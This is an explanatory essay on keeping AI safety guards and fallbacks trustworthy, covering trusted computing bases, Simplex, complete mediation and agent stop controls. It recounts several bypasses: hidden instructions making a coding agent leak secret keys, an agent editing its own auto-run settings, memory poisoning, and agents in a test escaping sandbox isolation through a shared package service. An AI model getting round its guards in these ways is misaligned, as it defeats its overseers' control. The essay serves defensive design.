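# How much an AI safety fallback may grow or change before it stops being trustworthy

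## What a safety fallback is and why security engineers keep trusted parts small

A safety fallback is what a machine or computer system does when the part normally in charge is no longer trusted, based on human judgment or an automatic check. The system may stop, return to an earlier state, or hand control to something simpler. For example, a train may stop when a fault appears. Fallbacks also suit AI systems that are capable enough to be useful but not understood well enough to run unchecked.

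Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain the software behind its payment service while customers are using it. Each change the agent proposes goes first to a guard, which can allow, hold or refuse it. The guard gets information from monitors. One monitor checks for commands that touch customer records, another tracks the rate of failed payments, and either might be a learned model. When the guard refuses something serious, the fallback revokes the agent's access keys and restores the last version of the software that a person approved. The agent is the guarded system, and the guard, monitors and fallback together make up the safeguard.

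The fallback in this case could be a forty-line script that an engineer can read in ten minutes, but the trusted part includes more than the script, which runs only when the guard triggers it. If the guard passes a harmful change, or the agent finds a way to install code without going through the guard, the script never runs. It can also run too late, because restoring last week's code does not bring back payment records that the agent's change has already deleted. Anyone approving a change to one piece of the safeguard therefore has to judge the whole safeguard.

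### Reference monitors and the trusted computing base

Security engineers faced this problem when organisations began to share machines. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on one computer at the same time, some of them writing their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on how to make that safe. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access who tries to subvert the operating system. An AI agent with working credentials is in much the same position.

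The panel built its answer on the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, data or a device, this mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what the program may do. The list can be laid out as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and entries such as "read", "write" or "execute". Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to check every attempt at access, and to be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that can be shown to be complete.

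The mechanism must be tamper-proof because anyone who can alter it can switch the security off. Every reference must also go through it. If operators suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse, so an exemption granted for convenience enlarges the part that people have to trust. The mechanism must be small because the system's security depends on it, and there is no basis for certifying the system unless somebody can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases.

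Anderson applied the requirements to a machine then in service, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which amounts to a simple reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. If GCOS III itself is treated as the reference monitor, the trusted part was 200,000–300,000 instructions long, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Outsiders had also already broken into GCOS III in several exercises.

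Those exercises also show why the panel insisted on completeness. A "tiger team" that the owners hire to break into a system can reveal flaws. If the team fails, Anderson observed, the owners have learned only that the security of the system is unknown. (No known team had failed at the time.)

During the 1970s, security engineers turned such experience into design principles. One of these, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. This is sound advice for any program, but especially for protection mechanisms, because the errors that matter in them do not show up in normal use. Honest users never try forbidden routes, so one can stay open for years while every feature works. Finding it takes line-by-line inspection, which is practical only when the code is short.

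Complete mediation means that the guard checks authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Approvals that the guard stores to save time are suspect, because someone may have withdrawn the permission after it was granted.

Two further principles support these. Under fail-safe defaults, the guard refuses everything that isn't on a list of allowed actions. A mistake in that list usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Least privilege gives each program only the powers its job requires, which limits both the damage from an error and the number of programs an auditor has to read afterwards. A design that breaks any of these principles may still be sound, but it should be examined more closely.

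Security engineers call the whole trusted part of a system the trusted computing base, or TCB. The term became standard through the "Orange Book", the evaluation criteria of the US Department of Defense (1985), where it meant the security-relevant portions of a system. A slightly more general definition fits AI safeguards, in which the TCB is everything that must work correctly for a stated safety claim to hold. Engineers can't shrink the TCB just by labelling fewer components as trusted. When they add security to a system built without it, the TCB tends to include most of the system, because a fault almost anywhere can defeat the added checks.

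The criteria ranked systems in four divisions, from D up to A. Confidence in a system came mostly from testing in the lower divisions, and from the structure of the design and increasingly rigorous analysis in the higher ones. The Department of Defense noted that at the top, the reference monitor is strong enough for most other components to be completely untrusted. Engineers keep trusted parts small so that they can examine that code thoroughly and not have to vouch for the rest.

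### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers arrived at a similar division of labour and worked out in detail how early a fallback has to step in, a question the reference monitor leaves open.

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) use the rescue to introduce a family of designs in which a simple mechanism filters the commands of a controller that nobody can fully verify, in this case the pilot.

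Simplex is the best-known member of the family. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe its three parts: an advanced controller built for performance, a baseline controller that engineers have certified in advance to keep the machine within a safe region, and a decision module, also certified in advance, that chooses between them.

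1. The advanced controller reads the state of the machine and proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the machine could be by the time of the next decision.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the baseline controller takes over now.

Everything turns on the third step. Hobbs and colleagues separate two sets of states. The constraint set, C_A, holds every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. The safe set, C_S, lies inside it and holds the states from which the system will go on obeying the rules. In symbols, if x(t) is the state at time t, then

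x(t₀) ∈ C_S implies x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

Membership of C_S is thus an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in C_A, but it is not in C_S because no brakes can stop it in time. A decision module that waited for a broken rule would always act too late. If the module decides once every s seconds, it must confirm that the machine cannot break a rule within that time and that every state the machine could be in at the end of it lies in C_S.

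The F-16 was losing more than 900 feet of altitude a second on average, which shows how narrow the margin can be. Acting too early is also a problem, because the mechanism is supposed to leave the primary controller's commands alone wherever safety permits.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses a sorting program to show why the complex part of a system can be arbitrarily complex. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. Suppose they also have a fast sorter that they cannot verify. They let it rearrange the items only through a small verified program, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any items and checks at the end whether the list is in order. If the order is wrong, or a timer runs out before the fast sorter finishes, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct no matter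 what takes the fast sorter's place, even a person sorting by hand.

Control systems rarely allow such a simple check, because often nobody can say whether a given command is the right one. Sha instead checks whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command, and accepts the command if so. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. This arrangement also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always gets to run on time.

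When those conditions hold, Hobbs and colleagues point out, verifying safety gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. By that reasoning, the payment company could replace its agent with a much larger model and keep its safety argument, as long as the new model can act only through the channels the guard already covers.

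How far this carries over to AI is less settled. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the same engineering to AI. They argue that strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works inside, which machine learning does not offer, so designers should put as little trust as possible in the learned parts and guard them with simpler, well-assured systems. But in a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) concede that a guard may need AI of its own, for instance to perceive other vehicles on a road. The payment company has a similar difficulty. An engineer can use equations of motion to calculate how much height an F-16 needs to pull up, but has no such equations for predicting whether a proposed edit will leak customer data next month. Designers will be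 under constant pressure to make a guard that judges such things cleverer, and so bigger.

### Growth and change

Engineers can freely enlarge the guarded system and replace its parts, but growth and change in the safeguard itself are two separate worries. A safeguard grows when it gains code, monitors or powers. It changes when somebody alters it after approval, whether or not it gets bigger. GCOS III was already too large when Anderson's panel examined it, so a ban on alterations would not have helped. A one-character edit to the threshold at which a guard refuses an action doesn't make the guard any larger, but it can make every earlier test irrelevant.

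A safeguard usually grows through a series of good ideas. The payment company adds a monitor that searches the agent's log messages for signs of trouble, and it catches real faults. But the agent writes those messages, so its output now reaches code inside the TCB. The engineers then let the guard correct small mistakes in a proposed change instead of refusing it, which saves hours of work but also lets the guard write to the live service. Each addition has a benefit that is easy to measure, but it also makes the analysis of the safeguard a little less complete, and the engineers won't see that in ordinary operation.

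Additions also interact. Phan and colleagues show that wrapping each component in its own independent Simplex container does not make the whole system safe. They use the example of a ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, the planning component turns the rover back towards the last charging station. This works only if the navigation component gets it there within an energy budget, and only navigation's baseline controller guarantees this. If planning falls back while navigation keeps using its advanced controller, the rover can be stranded even though planning's safeguard worked. They fix this by making the two components switch together. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France 447 wholly or partly to unexpected interactions between components that were each working as required. The number of pairs that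 could interact in this way grows from 10 with five monitors to 45 with ten.

Changing a fallback can invalidate the evidence that the safeguard works. Say the payment company's fallback restores the approved version in twenty seconds, and the engineers set the guard to trigger early enough for that. Someone then improves the fallback so that it verifies every file before restoring it. The new version is more thorough and passes all its own tests, but it takes three minutes, so the unchanged guard now triggers too late. This follows from the definition of the safe set, C_S. Hobbs and colleagues stress that its size and shape depend on the controller, so the new fallback has a different boundary, but the decision module still uses the old one.

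Simplex began as a way to make changes safe, mainly changes to the complex part. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The new component first runs beside the old one, and the system monitors its output without using it. Once that output has settled, the system switches to the new component, and it can return to the old one if the switch fails. Where a subsystem needs a safety unit, all communication between the replaceable components and the outside goes through that unit, so that it can hold a misbehaving component in a safe state.

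The security texts are stricter about the trusted part. The Department of Defense required that trusted mechanisms be continuously protected against tampering and unauthorized changes. Anderson warned that when the manufacturer maintains the software, as nearly all manufacturers did, the owner cannot certify that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a hidden way past the controls. The panel therefore wanted the security functions gathered into one or a few modules, written in a secure environment by people with security clearances.

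The person who signs off on a safeguard needs to respond differently to growth than to change. If the safeguard has changed but is still small, engineers can repeat the analysis and be as confident in it as before. If it has grown too large to analyze, they can only run more tests. Passing those tests would not show that the safeguard has no flaws, just as a tiger team's failure to break into an Air Force system would not show that the system was secure.

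## Listing everything the fallback depends on

Nobody can tell whether the trusted part of a system has grown without first knowing what is in it. Engineers tend to point to the guard, since that is the piece they built for safety. But what belongs in the TCB depends on the safety claim, and they can work it out in four steps:

1. Write down one safety claim, precise enough that someone could show it to be false.
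2. Take each component in turn. Suppose it does the worst thing it can while everything else works, and ask whether the claim could then fail. If it could, the component goes on the list.
3. For each item on the list, ask what it relies on and who can alter it, and put those through step 2 as well.
4. Stop at things that nobody in the organisation can examine or change, such as the circuitry of a processor, and record them as assumptions.

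A usable safety claim specifies the guarded system, the outcome it rules out, any time limit, and what an adversary can do. Without these details, people could disagree about whether a given failure disproves a claim such as "The agent will not harm the payment service." In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the long-term memory of AI agents, the attacker controls everything that tools return, including error messages, but not the commands that the user types. The design therefore has to prevent the attacker from controlling those commands, so its trusted computing base (TCB) includes the channel that distinguishes typed text from pasted text and tool output.

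Step 2 will omit two components that can each catch the same harm, because the claim still holds if only one of them fails. The pair therefore needs its own entry. This matters most when one adversary can attack both. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, attacks tuned separately against a model and its guard can get past the two together.

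### The payment company's inventory

The payment company and the details and figures that follow are invented. Every edit, command and deployment that the company's coding agent proposes goes to an action gate, a 2,000-line guard that checks it against a 300-line policy file of permitted files, commands and destinations. The gate also sends each edit to a learned monitor, which scores from 0 to 1 how likely the edit is to expose customer records. The gate refuses any edit that scores above a threshold set in the policy file.

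After a serious refusal, the fallback script still revokes the agent's credentials and restores the last approved build, but it now also hands unfinished tasks to an older model. Adding the handover lengthened the script from 40 lines to 150.

The company settles on this claim: "No action by the coding agent takes effect on the live service if the policy file forbids it or if it would expose customer records. Within one minute of a serious refusal, the agent has no working credentials and the service is running the last build a person approved."

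The list includes the gate and also the policy file, because even a gate with no bugs will permit whatever a bad line in that file permits. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its list of exceptions included a simple network test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how a researcher showed that instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to send out secret keys.

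The fallback also depends on the deployment log, where the script looks up which build was last approved so that it can restore it. Anyone who can write to the log, including the database administrators, can therefore choose what the fallback installs. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running AI agents, keeps an administrator with direct database access inside the TCB for much the same reason, because that person can alter the evidence.

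Revocation depends on the credential service. To save time, the company's servers accept a valid key for ten minutes before checking it with that service again, so a revoked key can keep working for up to ten minutes. The claim is therefore already false, even though every component works as designed. The engineers would have missed this if the claim had been only that the fallback revokes credentials.

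People belong on the list too. Six managers can approve an action that the gate has held, and a careless approval defeats the gate just as a bug does. *Agent libOS* counts human operators as trusted when they accept an approval. The standard definition of a TCB, reproduced in IT Law Wiki's *Trusted computing*, already makes security depend partly on staff entering the right settings, such as a user's clearance.

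After a first pass, the inventory looks like this:

| Component | Owner | Size | How verified | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action gate | Security team | 2,000 lines | Two engineers read every line; automated tests | Three security engineers |
| Gate's libraries and language runtime | Outside maintainers | 90,000 lines | Maintainers' own tests | Maintainers; anyone who can publish to the company's package store, including the agent |
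| Policy file | Payments team | 300 lines | One person reads each edit | Anyone who can edit the payment repository, including the agent |
| Monitor's weights | Machine-learning team | 8 billion parameters | 5,000 test edits | Machine-learning team |
| Monitor's prompt | Machine-learning team | 60 lines | The same test edits | Machine-learning team |
| Monitor's training data | Machine-learning team | 40,000 labelled edits | Staff rechecked 500 labels | Labelling contractor; the agent, which wrote most of the edits |
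| Fallback script | Operations team | 150 lines | Monthly drill | Eight operations engineers |
| Older model | Machine-learning team | 30 billion parameters | Two years of use | Machine-learning team |
| Deployment log | Release team | 2 million entries | Nightly consistency check | Release software; two database administrators |
| Credential service and signing keys | Security team | 40,000 lines, 12 keys | Yearly outside audit | Supplier; security team |
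| Update channel for the safeguard | Operations team | 3,000 lines | None | Eight operations engineers |
| Operating system and cloud platform | Supplier | Tens of millions of lines | Assumed to work | Supplier; four administrators |
| Approvers of exceptions | Head of payments | Six people | Yearly training | Head of payments |

The team expected to vouch for 2,000 lines but ended up with a list of thirteen dependencies. People have read every line of only two, the gate and the policy file. The update channel has had no checks, although it can replace the gate overnight.

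The older model is on the list only because its actions skip the gate, an exemption the engineers granted after two years without trouble. If the company sends those actions through the gate and extends the claim to cover them, it can remove the model's row, and the fallback will no longer depend on 30 billion parameters that nobody can interpret.

The table leaves out the coding agent because the claim begins "whatever the coding agent proposes". Being able to leave it out is the purpose of the gate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes the language model as an untrusted generator of code but still includes its weights and system prompt in the TCB, because tampering with them undermines security. This difference affects which changes need approval. Giving the agent a new model changes the TCB under the survey's definition, but not under the payment company's claim, as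 long as that claim holds for any model.

Failures in some rows would do far more damage than failures in others. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design that passes signed security information between an agent's controls, makes this distinction for cryptographic keys. Someone who steals one processing stage's key can impersonate that stage but still has to satisfy the other checks, whereas a stolen root key defeats every guarantee that depends on it. At the payment company, someone with the monitor's key could forge low scores, but the gate would still apply the policy file. Someone with the key that signs approved builds could make the fallback install any build they chose.

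### When a learned model is on the list

Three of the rows exist because the payment company uses a learned monitor. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as a component or assumption that an attacker cannot influence, and explains why a model fits poorly in one. The monitor barely meets that definition, because the agent influences it with every edit it writes.

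The first difficulty is that a model's behaviour is probabilistic. Conventional hardware can mark a region of memory as data, and the processor will then never run its contents as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine building a defence on a marker that works only most of the time. If a guard refuses 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. A methodical attacker may need far fewer, because search techniques can find inputs that look harmless to a model but break the policy.

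This limits the value of the monitor's test score. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of the harmful edits among its 5,000 test cases. That is useful evidence about honest mistakes of the same kind, but weak evidence about edits that somebody has designed to score well. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of DataSentinel, a detector that uses a second language model to spot planted instructions. It was almost perfectly accurate against existing attacks, but researchers then found that it was structurally weak because its secret key shares a context window with the text it inspects.

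No one can prove that the model will always follow the policy. A proof would have to show that the model meets its specification, and a model that judges security has no exact specification of which actions it should allow after a given history. Engineers can at least write one for the gate and compare the code with it.

Policies that vary by task make this problem worse. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by now it may have read text that an attacker wrote. If another model works out the new permissions, that model becomes part of the TCB, and the company has a new policy for every task instead of one 300-line file that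 a person has read.

Christodorescu and colleagues recommend checking a model's decisions against facts that do not depend on a model. They cite SkillFence, a system that corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings by consulting the user's browsing history and installed apps. But they call provable defences on a probabilistic trusted computing base "challenging—perhaps impossible" and list them as an open problem.

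Some designers keep models out of the trusted computing base (TCB). *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a TCB made up of a parser, a policy engine, an information-flow checker, tool adapters and an append-only log, none of which may depend on a language model. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also puts learned classifiers outside the TCB, but concedes that some policy decisions may depend on them, such as deciding what kind of data a file contains. In those cases, the fixed code enforces whatever the classifier decided.

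Whether that exclusion is sound depends on the claim. A wrong classification cannot falsify the claim that no action takes effect without a policy decision, but it can falsify the claim that no action exposes customer records, even if the code enforces the classification faithfully. The payment company could remove all three of the monitor's rows by deleting the words "or if it would expose customer records", but it would then no longer promise what its customers care about most.

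There is a good argument that such promises need a learned component. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that rules like "do not share sensitive data" use words whose meaning depends on context, which formal policy languages cannot express. A fixed rule can keep the agent out of the customer database, but it won't detect that a new error message includes a customer's name.

The paper nevertheless argues for removing models from enforcement. It proposes translating instructions from ordinary language into a formal policy that a deterministic guard applies, and it acknowledges that any automatic check of the translation will be probabilistic. This moves the learned component to an earlier stage, the translation. The change is an improvement for the payment company's fixed policy file, because a person can read the translation before it takes effect, but people won't have time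 to do that when the policy changes with every task.

A compromise is to let the model refuse actions but never permit them. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, combine permissions from different sources in this way:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is the set of actions that the developer allows, S_ops the set that the operator allows and S_ctx the set that the current context allows. The agent may take only actions that are in all three sets, so adding another judge can only shrink S_eff. The payment company's monitor works the same way, so however badly it errs, it cannot make the gate permit something that the policy file forbids. It can still refuse good work or miss an edit that exposes records.

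### What AgentKernel and Agenra trust

AgentKernel is a proposed operating-system layer that controls everything an agent reads, remembers and does. Zou and colleagues list its trusted computing base (TCB) as a central registry that issues identities to agents, a local kernel that holds their keys, three adapters through which agents reach models, tools and storage, the part of Linux that restricts running programs, and the cryptography. They place the agent and its model outside the TCB. But they note in their limitations section that two components inside the TCB are language-model classifiers, one screening incoming text and the other judging doubtful actions.

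Zou and colleagues call the resulting base "large" and say they have not minimised it. The three adapters limit how much of it an agent can touch, but they don't reduce how much of it has to work. The registry's signing key is a single point of trust, and anyone who stole it could forge any agent's identity. The paper also leaves open who should write an agent's permissions and how anyone would check that a tool's declared permissions match its behaviour. An approver would have to fill in those rows of the list independently.

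*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) starts with a small core that checks each call an agent makes, with machine-checked proofs about the core's functions. It then lists what else has to be right: the Python code that translates policies and carries messages to the core, the compiler, the scanners that label data, and the descriptions of what each tool does. The core checks that a reviewer's approval exists, but cannot check whether the reviewer judged well.

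The running example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues shows how much depends on the policy, since the core worked correctly throughout. An agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The original policy required the text to carry a "public" label but did not restrict its source. When the researchers replayed calls captured during their trials, that policy admitted five sends with text from the wrong source. They then required the text to come from the tool that strips out private fields. The new policy rejected all five sends and still allowed all six legitimate orders of work, but it would accept an attacker's text that had first passed through the stripping tool.

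Tool descriptions can fail in the same way. In another test, the description of a batch-deletion tool left out some of the tool's effects, and the core allowed an undeclared deletion.

Agenra's account is more useful for someone approving a change, because it attaches specific assumptions to each guarantee. However, Agenra is small partly because its claim is narrower. It doesn't cover working out what the user meant or labelling arbitrary content, the jobs for which AgentKernel uses language models. For the work Agenra does cover, the proofs greatly strengthen one row of the inventory and leave most of the others unchanged.

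### Common errors

The most common mistake is to count only the guard's own code. *AGATE* (2026), a guard that sits between an agent and its tools, relies on the surrounding software to intercept each call, deliver genuine approvals and protect the stored policy. The paper notes that leaving the rest of that software out of the trusted computing base (TCB) "does not remove these dependencies". The payment company would make the same mistake if it wrote only "2,000 lines" on the approval form and left out the software those lines depend on.

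A guard can also fail because it shares a dependency with the system it guards. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks an agent's actions with a policy engine that runs in the same process as the agent. Zou and colleagues point out that a compromised agent could therefore change the policy in memory or skip the check. Agenra has a milder version of this problem. Its core runs separately, but the boundary between the agent and the surrounding Python code would not hold against arbitrary Python.

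Shared services can be harder to spot. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test environment used a shared package service to get around the isolation between their sandboxes. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the independence of security controls among its lessons. The payment company's gate also relies on a shared package service, since it loads its libraries from a store the agent can publish to.

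The most direct error is to let the guarded system change the guard's settings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, which could edit its own settings file. Planted instructions could make Amp add commands to the list of commands that ran automatically. The researchers recommend that agents be unable to modify such files and that a person approve any change. The payment company's policy file sits in the repository that its agent maintains, so changing the threshold from 0.8 to 1 in that file would switch off every refusal based on the monitor's score.

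Data can act as a setting without looking like one. In another case that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, a malicious document could add lasting instructions to the memories ChatGPT stores about a user. For the payment company, the equivalent is the monitor's training data. The agent wrote most of the 40,000 edits the monitor learned from, so the agent's editing patterns have shaped what the monitor classifies as normal.

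Searching the last column of the inventory for the guarded system is a quick way to find most of these problems. The payment company's agent appears there three times. The company can move the policy file to a repository the agent cannot write to, and have the gate load its libraries from a store only the security team controls. The training data is harder to fix because a monitor for this agent has to learn from edits like the agent's own. The company can at least choose which edits to include and have people label them without relying on the agent's explanations.

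## Checking that no action can avoid the guard

The payment company's inventory lists what has to work for its safety claim to hold, but it does not show that the agent's actions ever reach the gate. An engineer could read all 2,000 lines of the gate, find no mistakes, and still know nothing about a command that bypasses it. Suppose the agent also holds a key to an outside payment processor, left over from an early trial. The company has no assurance about what the agent does with that key, however much it improves the gate.

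Sending 999 of every 1,000 actions through the gate doesn't help much, because an attacker can look for the one that skips it. A monitor that is right 99% of the time has the same weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues studied eleven real attacks and attribute some of them partly to incomplete mediation, meaning that some actions were not checked.

### How well existing stop controls work

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that repeatedly lets a model choose tools and then runs them. Most frameworks have controls for pausing an agent until a person approves an action, cancelling a run, or ending it after a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls do what their names suggest in six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. To pass, a control had to prevent actions from taking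 effect during a pause or after a rejection or stop, and from running twice when the agent resumed.

None of the six frameworks passed every check. CrewAI asks for a person's review only after a tool has run. The other five can ask beforehand, but in all five the request for approval paused only its own branch. Frameworks often run several actions in one step to save time, so other actions in that step went ahead while the person was still deciding, and a rejection came too late to stop them. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions in later steps did.

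Khan then ran four language models through LangGraph on three tasks that tend to produce this pattern. A consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. These are older models, and the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, models mostly made several lookups at once and then took actions one at a time. But whenever a model in the 1,200 runs did produce the pattern, the action went through. DeepSeek's model never produced it, but its successor might.

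Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small guard that runs as a separate process outside the framework. Each tool must call SoundGate before acting and may proceed only if it returns "release". SoundGate holds actions that need approval, and it blocks any action that a person has rejected, that has already run, or that belongs to a cancelled run. When Khan routed the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, no action took effect during the pause. In twenty customer-service episodes, it released all twenty legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each.

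Khan also proved that a model of SoundGate's decision logic has the intended properties, and this work exposed two defects that earlier testing had missed. However, the guarantee that no rejected action takes effect depends on every tool waiting for a release. The proofs cover only the decisions, so whoever installs the guard has to make sure that every tool waits. Khan calls finding all the tools in a real codebase "the true integration cost".

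### Making the guard the only way through

Engineers can establish complete mediation in four steps:

1. Take away the guarded system's standing credentials, meaning keys that work without fresh permission.
2. Force everything it does to the outside world through one interface.
3. Refuse everything else by default.
4. Test each channel, such as network connections or shared files, by which an action could leave.

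Credentials come first because an agent that finds a route around the guard can do much less without a working key. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design built around this idea. An agent proposes a change to a company's infrastructure, and a separate approval system signs a certificate stating exactly what the change is and how long the approval lasts. The agent cannot carry out the change itself and must go through a broker, the only component from which the target systems accept changes.

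The broker checks that the signature is genuine, that the request matches the certificate, and that the certificate is still valid and unused. It also checks that the system it is about to change still looks as it did at approval. If all these checks pass, the broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to that task, makes the change and records the result.

The prototype by He and Yu is about 4,200 lines of code and works with Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and with Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. In Kubernetes, the agent's account has no permission to create, alter or delete protected resources. In AWS, organisation-wide rules block high-risk changes unless they come from the broker or a temporary session it issued.

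He and Yu tested the broker with 1,000 cases of each of nine problems, such as reused certificates and requests that did not match their certificates, and no unsafe change got through. This is good evidence that the broker's checks work, but weaker evidence that agents cannot bypass it, because none of the nine problems involved an agent contacting the target system directly. He and Yu's security argument assumes that agents have no standing credentials and that the target systems refuse changes from anyone but the broker. Somebody has to check both assumptions in the company's own accounts, and again whenever permissions change.

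An agent can also do harm without a credential, for instance by writing a file that another program acts on. Khan compares several ways of forcing actions through the guard, which differ most in what happens when a developer overlooks a tool:

| Method | What it relies on | What it covers | If a developer overlooks a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap each tool in code that asks the guard | Developers remembering | Wrapped tools only | The tool acts unchecked |
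| Scan the source code for unwrapped tools | A program that recognises risky calls | Direct calls to known tools | The scan may miss it |
| Block every network destination except the guard | Operating system | Network traffic from the confined program | The connection fails |
| Block file writes and local communication | Operating system | Channels that network rules miss | The attempt fails |

Blocking everything except the guard applies fail-safe defaults to whole channels. If the developer overlooks a tool, it fails the first time someone uses it, so the developer finds out that day.

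Khan tested the last method with a stand-in tool that tried to write a file, contact another program on the same machine and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the block and failed with it, while a request through the guard still worked. The successes without the block indicate that the block caused the failures, and the working request indicates that the tool wasn't simply broken.

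### What a guard can enforce

Some policies are beyond a guard even when every action reaches it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers a guard that watches a program's steps as they come and can halt the program before a bad one. He proves that such a guard can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

- Each run obeys or breaks the policy on its own, whatever happens in other possible runs.
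- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

If P(σ) means that run σ obeys the policy, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of that run, the second and third conditions are

¬P(τ) implies ¬P(τσ) for every finite run τ and every continuation σ,

¬P(σ) implies ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The guard only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program when it tries to send a message.

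No such guard can enforce the policy that every customer who pays receives the service. The seller might still deliver no matter how long the customer has waited, so there is no step at which the policy has definitely failed. Halting the seller would prevent the delivery that the policy requires.

These limits affect the payment company's claim twice. Whether an edit exposes customer records depends partly on information flow, meaning what somebody could infer about the records from what the service displays. This depends on what the service would have displayed if the records had been different, so it can't be determined from one run. The company can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no outgoing messages after reading the customer table, but that will also block harmless messages.

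A guard can't enforce the promise to restore the service within a minute, for another reason. Missing the deadline is a definite bad event, but halting the agent doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing. The company can keep the promise only if the fallback finishes in time.

Even an enforceable policy works only if it covers every action it is meant to control. Schneider points out that the rule about sending messages must define "send" to include every way to send one, and some of those may be deep in the system.

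A guard can do more if it has options besides halting. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes edit automata, which are guards that can also suppress or insert actions. In the paper's example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes apples before paying, the guard holds that action back. If the customer pays next, the guard lets both actions through together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and abandons the purchase. A guard that could only halt would have to let customers take apples with no assurance that they would pay, or turn away everyone who did not pay first.

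Bauer and colleagues prove that, despite this extra power, edit automata can enforce only safety properties if the program can perform any actions in any order and the guard must leave every acceptable run untouched. They can enforce more if the guard may interfere with some acceptable runs. For example, the market's guard abandons an honest customer's purchase if the customer browses between taking the apples and paying. No guard can hold back an action on a channel it doesn't control, such as a program's direct connection to an output device.

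### Holding actions and choosing where to check them

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses holding to protect AI agents against planted instructions. The first step of an attack often looks like ordinary work. For example, an agent setting up a project might save a script that a web page recommends, and the script tries to send a secret key to a stranger only when it runs. A guard that has to decide immediately must either block many useful scripts or accept some dangerous ones.

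KAIROS runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with few connections to the outside, and checks file changes and network requests as they leave. A written policy settles most of them, and KAIROS holds many of the rest. It saves doubtful file changes to a copy that only the agent can see. If a doubtful request would change something elsewhere, KAIROS delays it and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The agent keeps working. Before any held action becomes irreversible, a person or a second language model looks at what has happened since and releases or discards the action. Requests for information can't wait, because the agent needs the answer, so the reviewer decides on doubtful ones immediately.

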